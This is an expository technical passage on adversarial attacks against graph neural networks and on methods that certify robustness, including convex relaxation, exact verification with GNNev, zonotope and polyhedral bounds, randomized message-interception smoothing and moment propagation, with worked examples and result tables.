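| HANG | PubMed | 89.9 | 86.6 | 69.6 |
| HANG-quad | Citeseer | 71.9 | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| HANG-quad | PubMed | 88.1 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| GRAND | Citeseer | 75.0 | 36.7 | 30.1 |
| GRAND | PubMed | 88.4 | 45.0 | 36.2 |

On PubMed, HANG lost only 3.3 points under the transferred attack but 20.4 under the attack on HANG itself. It still did much better than GRAND, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the attacker not knowing the model.

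HANG-quad's results are harder to interpret. On PubMed, full access to the network didn't help the attacker. On Citeseer, another gradient attack with full access left accuracy at 72.2 percent, slightly above the clean figure. These differences are within the variation between runs. HANG-quad may be robust to attacks of this size, or the attacks may have failed because their gradients were useless. Its energy function contains a sine, whose slope repeatedly changes sign, so a gradient could easily point the wrong way. HANG-quad also lost most of its accuracy to a transferred attack with a larger budget, so damaging perturbations exist. A search that doesn't use gradients could show whether smaller perturbations can also cause damage.

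No one seems to have tried an adaptive attack that edits only the features of existing nodes on either the orthonormal-weight or the stable-dynamics designs, so the explanations behind these designs remain untested in that respect.

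## What can be proved about where a perturbed representation ends up?

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given budget changes a prediction. A failed attack doesn't prove this, even if the attack is adaptive. Researchers usually obtain a certificate by working out where the victim's final representation could go and checking whether any of those places belong to another class.

### The reachable set

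Let $B$ be the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The reachable set of a victim $v$ contains every final representation that these perturbations can produce:

$$\mathcal{R}_v = \{\tilde h_v^{(L)}(\delta) : \delta \in B\}.$$

If this set lies entirely inside the region of $v$'s current class, no attack within the budget can succeed. If it extends into other classes' regions but not into the target region $R_t$, the attacker can cause an error but can't make the model predict class $t$.

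In the version of the four-node graph where $a$, $v$ and $b$ contain the first word and $c$ contains the second, an attacker who can flip both words at $a$ can give $v$ four pairs of scores: (0.77, 0.23), (0.58, 0.23), (0.77, 0.42) and (0.58, 0.42). The first score is larger in every pair, so the list is a certificate that no such attack succeeds. In the version where $b$ contains the second word, the reachable set includes (0.54, 0.65), the result of the successful attack found earlier.

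Real budgets allow too many perturbations to list. There are about $10^{29}$ ways to flip 12 of the 1,433 words of a single Cora paper. Most methods therefore compute a larger, simpler set that is sure to contain the reachable set. If the larger set stays inside the victim's class, so does the reachable set. If the larger set crosses the class boundary, the method can't certify the prediction, but this doesn't show that an attack exists, because the part that crosses may contain no reachable points.

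### Bounds for each layer and a convex relaxation

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, developed the first method of this kind for feature changes in graph networks. It applies to GCNs whose features record which words a paper contains. The attacker may flip at most $q$ words at any one node and at most $Q$ words in total, at the victim or at any node close enough to influence it. For each competing class $c$, the method looks for the worst-case margin

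$$m(y, c) = \min_{\delta \in B}\,(s_y - s_c),$$

where $y$ is the victim's current class. The prediction is safe if this margin is positive for every $c$.

The method first computes a lower and an upper bound for every hidden unit. In the first layer, flipping a word changes a unit by the word's weight times the aggregation coefficient. Zügner and Günnemann keep the $q$ largest effects at each node and add up the $Q$ largest of these to get the greatest possible rise. They compute the greatest possible fall the same way. For a single unit in the first layer, these bounds are the tightest possible. In deeper networks, they pass the bounds from layer to layer as intervals.

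Next come the ReLUs. If a unit's limits are both positive or both negative, its ReLU is always on or always off, so it acts linearly. If the input $z$ can range from a negative value $R$ to a positive value $S$, the method lets the output $h$ take any value in a triangle:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{S\,(z - R)}{S - R}.$$

This step, the convex relaxation, makes all the constraints linear, so finding the lowest margin is a linear programme, which standard solvers handle well. The programme also allows fractional flips, but Zügner and Günnemann prove that whole flips always achieve the same minimum, so allowing fractions adds no error.

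The triangle does add error. Suppose an attacker can move a hidden value $x$ anywhere between −1 and 1, and the victim's margin is

$$0.6 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

The lowest true margin is 0.1, at $x = 0.5$, so the prediction is safe. With intervals alone, the first ReLU can be as high as 1 while the second is 0, which gives a lower bound of −0.4 on the margin. With triangles, the first ReLU can reach 0.75 at $x = 0.5$, where its true value is 0.5, and the lower bound is −0.15. This bound is tighter but still negative, so it can't certify that the prediction is safe.

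Solving a linear programme for every node and every class would be slow, so Zügner and Günnemann use its dual, a related maximisation problem in which any permitted solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower limit on the margin. They calculate a solution from a formula, which takes about as much computation as running the network once per class. Searching for the best dual solution instead would have raised the largest certifiable $Q$ by an average of only 0.5 flips on Cora-ML, 0.2 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed.

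Zügner and Günnemann use the same calculation to find the flips likely to do the most damage. They apply these flips to the real network, and if the prediction changes, they have found an attack. Each node is therefore certified, attackable or undecided. At every budget they tried, at most 30 percent of nodes were undecided, so the relaxation is fairly tight for two-layer GCNs.

### Certified shares of nodes

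The next table gives the percentage of nodes certified against 12 flips and the accuracy on nodes without training labels. The robust training method adds a penalty whenever the lower bound on a node's margin falls below a threshold.

| Graph | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54 | 91 | 83 | 83 |
| Citeseer | 17 | 76 | 67 | 68 |
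| PubMed | 15 | 63 | 86 | 86 |

After ordinary training, Zügner and Günnemann found successful attacks on about a quarter of the nodes in Cora-ML and two thirds of those in Citeseer. Robust training greatly increased the shares of nodes certified as robust, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also uses the unlabelled nodes, treating the network's prediction for each as its label. The threshold for these nodes is lower because the prediction may be wrong, and training shouldn't make the network too confident in it.

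A certificate guarantees only that a prediction stays the same, whether or not it is correct. On Cora-ML, the robustly trained GCN classified about 85 percent of all nodes correctly, including those with training labels, and 91 percent of nodes had certificates. At least 6 percent of the nodes therefore had a certified wrong prediction. Each certificate applies only to one trained network and one budget, so these results don't conflict with the successful attacks by Finkelshtein and colleagues on a GCN trained this way.

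The budgets in the table differ more than they seem to because the limit per node was 1 percent of each dataset's vocabulary. That was 28 words on Cora-ML and 37 on Citeseer, so an attacker could make all 12 flips on the victim itself. On PubMed, the limit was 5 words, so the attacker had to spread 12 flips over at least three nodes.

Nodes with a medium number of neighbours tended to be the most robust. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that each neighbour of a poorly connected node has a large influence, while a well-connected node gives the attacker more places to edit. This qualifies the idea that having many neighbours protects a node by diluting each edit. Nodes surrounded by others of the same predicted class also tended to be robust. On Cora-ML, almost all nodes that could withstand 50 or more flips had the same predicted class as at least 80 percent of the nodes within two steps.

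### Exact answers from a constraint solver

Treating each combination of on and off separately gives an exact answer for the small example with two ReLUs. For $x$ below 0, both ReLUs are off and the margin is 0.6. Between 0 and 0.5, the margin is $0.6 - x$, and above 0.5 it is $x - 0.4$. The margin never falls below 0.1, so the prediction is safe. A network with $n$ undecided ReLUs can have $2^n$ combinations, so an exact verifier needs a way to rule out most of them without checking them individually.

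GNNev, the verifier from *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, passes this task to a mixed-integer solver, which handles yes-or-no choices and continuous values together. GNNev writes the network and the budget as constraints and adds the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted one. Any solution is an attack, and if the solver proves that none exists, the prediction is certified. Earlier exact verifiers handled only sum aggregation, but GNNev also handles the mean and the maximum.

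Verification takes a lot of computation mainly because the number of nodes involved grows quickly with each step away from the victim. GNNev therefore starts with the last layer alone and lets its inputs vary freely within precomputed limits. If this looser problem has no solution, the proof is complete and the solver can skip more distant nodes. Otherwise, GNNev adds the preceding layer and solves again.

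The table shows the average run time per node, in seconds, for three-layer networks on one processor core when the attacker can delete up to two edges.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7.8 | 19.8 | 32.1 |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 4,715 | 10.1 | 28.5 | 15.2 |

The feature tests used two larger graphs with far fewer features per node: Amazon, with 11,944 nodes and 25 features, and Yelp, with 45,954 nodes and 32 features. The attacker could change one feature to any value within the range found in the data. GNNev finished every run within its limit of 300 seconds per node. On Yelp, each of 13 features could, when changed alone, alter the prediction for half of the tested nodes. On Amazon, changing the length of a username to anything from 1 to 10 characters was enough to alter the prediction for 29.1 percent of nodes.

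These nodes were relatively easy to verify. The study sampled 1,000 correctly classified nodes from each of the two graphs, choosing only nodes that had between 2 and 200 others within three steps. The results don't show how long GNNev would need for a hub with thousands of nodes within three steps. GNNev limits each feature to a range but doesn't limit how many features change, so it can't directly check a budget of 12 flips.

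### Shapes that record how values move together

Interval bounds are loose partly because they treat hidden values as independent. In the four-node graph, if an edit to $a$ lies between −1 and 1, one layer of averaging changes $a$ by up to 0.5 and $v$ by half as much, in the same direction. A later unit that subtracts $a$'s value from $v$'s can change by at most 0.25. The interval bound on that change is 0.75, because it includes cases where $a$ rises while $v$ falls.

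Such errors build up with depth. On Cora, GNNev's upper and lower limits for sum aggregation were 0.6 apart on average after the first layer, 7.5 after the second and 92 after the third, although the attacker could delete only one edge. Some of this growth is real drift, but much of it probably comes from combinations of values that can't occur together.

Set-based methods replace the intervals with a shape that records these relations. One such shape, a zonotope, describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the example, the changes at $a$ and $v$ are $0.5u$ and $0.25u$ with the same unknown $u$, so subtracting the first from the second gives the correct result, $-0.25u$. Aggregation and weight matrices transform the shape exactly. An undecided ReLU usually requires an extra unknown to cover the error of treating it as linear, so the final shape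 may still be larger than the reachable set. In 2025, Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff developed a zonotope method for GCNs that allows for uncertainty in both features and edges.

*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) uses polyhedra, shapes defined by linear inequalities between values. The calculation is differentiable, so training can use it to make a GCN more robust. The method can also certify the graph collectively, by proving how many predictions stay unchanged under the same perturbation. Counting separate certificates understates this number because it lets the attacker choose a new best perturbation for each node. With one shared perturbation, the edits needed to change one prediction may use up the budget needed to change another.

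### Intercepting messages at random

All of these methods assume a limit on how much the features can change. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2022) instead lets the attacker rewrite all the features of a few nodes arbitrarily. Its proof relies on how likely the attacker's messages are to arrive.

As in the certificates for Soft Medoid, the prediction is a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph. To make each copy, the method deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and, with probability $p_a$, masks each node by replacing all its features with one fixed vector. If no message from an attacker node reaches the victim in a copy, the attack can't change that copy's vote.

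For an attacker node $w$ and a different victim $v$, let $P$ be the set of paths between them that are no longer than the number of layers and visit no node twice. The chance that a message arrives is at most

$$\Delta_w = \Big(1 - \prod_{r \in P}\big(1 - (1 - p_d)^{|r|}\big)\Big)(1 - p_a),$$

where $|r|$ is the number of edges on path $r$. The second factor is the chance that $w$ escapes masking, and the first is the chance that at least one path survives. An attack can then lower the leading class's share of the votes by at most $\Delta_w$ and raise another class's share by at most the same amount. The prediction is safe if the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than $2\Delta_w$.

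In one of their experiments, Scholten and colleagues used $p_d = 0.31$ and $p_a = 0.794$. With these values and two layers, the four-node graph gives:

| Attacker | Victim | Chance that a message arrives | Lead needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | $v$ | 0.206 | 41 |
| $b$ | $v$ | 0.173 | 35 |
| $a$ | $v$ | 0.142 | 28 |
| $a$ | $b$ | 0.098 | 20 |

The extra route through $c$ makes $b$ more dangerous to $v$ than $a$ is, as with influence weights under plain averaging. Suppose the classifier assigns $v$ its current class in 70 percent of the copies and the runner-up in 25 percent. This 45-point lead is enough to certify the prediction against any single attacker node, including $v$ itself. If the attacker controls both $a$ and $b$, the chance that at least one message arrives rises to 0.29, and the required lead rises to 58 points.

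The method can't certify anything once this chance reaches one half, even if every copy votes the same way. With masking alone, the chance for $n$ attacker nodes is $1 - p_a^n$. At $p_a = 0.85$, this is 0.48 for four nodes and 0.56 for five, so the method can certify against at most four attacker nodes, and only when the vote is nearly unanimous. Heavier masking would raise this limit but leave the network with less information to classify the victim.

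In tests on Cora-ML with a GAT, Scholten and colleagues certified more nodes when the attackers were at least two steps from the victim node than when they could also be direct neighbours. They kept accuracy at 79 percent by giving the network a separate, unmasked copy of the victim's own features, so these certificates don't cover attacks on those features.

Sparser graphs also gave better results. A preprocessing step cut the number of directed edges in Cora-ML from 15,962 to 14,606, which significantly increased the certified share against attackers two steps away. Accuracy stayed at 80 percent. Fewer edges mean fewer paths to intercept and fewer nodes within reach of the victim. The certificate assumes that the attacker edits features only after the preprocessing and the defender knows the true edges.

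The method works with any message-passing network. Scholten and colleagues tested it on GCNs, two kinds of attention network and Soft Medoid, and the attention networks gave the best combination of accuracy and certified robustness. They suggest that the GCN's coefficients, which depend on the number of neighbours, may work poorly when edges are randomly deleted. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the underlying network run once on the full graph. It holds with 99 percent confidence rather than certainty, because the vote shares are estimated from a finite number of random copies.

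### Passing means and variances through the network

*Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks* (Chernikova, Laber and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) starts from features that are uncertain before any attack, for example because of measurement error. It models the features as Gaussian and computes the mean and covariance of every hidden representation, layer by layer. The covariance measures how strongly errors at different nodes vary together, which matters because linked nodes share neighbours.

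Aggregation and multiplication by a weight matrix change means and covariances by simple, exact rules. If each node in the four-node graph has an independent error with variance 1, then after two layers of plain averaging the error at $v$ has variance 0.27, the sum of the squared influence weights for $v$. ReLUs and other nonlinear functions have no such simple rule, so Chernikova and colleagues approximate them with polynomials.

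To get a certificate, they combine the result with the earlier Lipschitz limit on how far an attack can reduce a margin, $\sqrt{2}\,C\epsilon$ for an attack of length $\epsilon$ and a network with Lipschitz constant $C$. If the margin over class $c$ has mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and the defender accepts a probability $\pi_c$ of losing to that class, the safe length is

$$\epsilon < \min_{c \neq y}\; \frac{\mu_c - \sigma_c\sqrt{(1 - \pi_c)/\pi_c}}{\sqrt{2}\,C} .$$

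The square root comes from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can fall far below its mean. In the earlier Lipschitz example, the safe length for an edit to $a$ falls from 0.25 to 0.16 if noise makes $v$'s margin vary around a mean of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the defender accepts a 5 percent risk.

The probability refers to the noise in the features. For at least 95 percent of the possible noise values, no perturbation shorter than $\epsilon$ changes the prediction. This guarantee requires the true mean and variance of the margin. In a network with ReLUs, the method only approximates them and does not bound the error, so the safe lengths it computes for such networks are estimates.

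On Cora, Chernikova and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the features and certified 72 percent of the correctly classified nodes in a three-layer GCN with ReLUs. A node appears to count as certified if its safe length is above zero. These lengths were at most about 2 percent of the length of the node's feature vector. Adding one word to a typical Cora paper of 19 words is a change of about 23 percent on the same measure, so the certificates don't cover changing even one word. One reason the safe lengths are so small is the large Lipschitz constant, 507.

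They also compared their method with Gaussian smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. On average across graphs and networks, smoothing certified 99 percent of nodes, while their method certified 49 to 56 percent, depending on the approximation. On small graphs, their method took 2 to 27 seconds, while smoothing took about 574. On larger graphs, only the simplest approximation was consistently faster than smoothing.

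### Budgets, guarantees and costs

| Method | What the attacker can change | What the certificate guarantees | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation | A limited number of words, 12 in the main tests | No such change alters the prediction | About one run of the network per class |
| GNNev | Any feature within a set range, or a few edges | No such change alters the prediction | 8 to 32 seconds per node, for edge deletions |
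| Message interception | All features of a few nodes | No such change alters the majority vote, with 99 percent confidence | 17 seconds for the test nodes of Cora-ML |
| Moment propagation | Features, by a vector of limited length | 95 percent probability of no change, if the means and variances are correct | 3,504 seconds for Cora with ReLUs |

The shares of nodes that these methods certify aren't comparable. Certifying 91 percent of nodes against 12 word flips is a stronger result than certifying 72 percent against changes much smaller than one flip. Message interception suits cases where an attacker has taken over whole accounts, while convex relaxation suits cases where the attacker can make only a few edits but can place them anywhere near the victim. GNNev is the only one of the four methods that gives a definite answer for every node, provided the solver finishes.

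### Certificates against one chosen class

All of these studies count a prediction as certified only if it is safe from every wrong class, so none reports how many nodes are safe from one chosen class. This makes no difference on Amazon and Yelp, which have two classes. With more classes, a certificate against one chosen class is easier to obtain, and most of the methods already compute what it needs.

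If the current class $y$ outscores class $t$ under every allowed perturbation, then $t$ can never have the highest score. Zügner and Günnemann compute a separate lower bound on $y$'s lead over each competing class, so a positive bound for $t$ rules out $t$ even if another class's bound is negative. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, built an exact verifier that checks only one competitor, the next class in numerical order, to keep the problem manageable. Its certificates rule out only that class, so they don't prove robustness to untargeted attacks.

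The same approach works for message interception. Suppose the votes for $v$ are 70 percent for the current class, 25 percent for the runner-up and 5 percent for $t$. An attacker who controls $a$ and $b$ might make the runner-up win, because the current class leads it by 45 points, less than the 58 needed to rule this out. But the lead over $t$ is 65 points, so this attacker can't change the prediction to $t$. For moment propagation, the defender can assign the whole 5 percent risk to one class instead of dividing it among seven. On Cora, the mean margin then must exceed zero by 4.4 standard deviations instead of 11.8.

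Comparing $t$ only with the current class can still miss some safe cases. In the earlier three-class example, one edit to $v$ lifted the target class above the true class, but the third class stayed ahead of both. If the attacker could use only that edit, at full strength or less, $v$ would never reach the target. A complete test would ask whether the target can outscore all other classes at once:

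$$\max_{\delta \in B}\; \min_{c \neq t}\,(s_t - s_c) > 0 .$$

GNNev could check whether a perturbation can move a node into class $t$ with a small change to its constraints, requiring $t$ to score at least as high as every other class. Convex relaxation could rule out $t$ whenever it proves that some other class scores higher than $t$ under every allowed perturbation. No one seems to have run either test, so it is unknown how many nodes without an ordinary certificate still cannot be pushed into a particular class.
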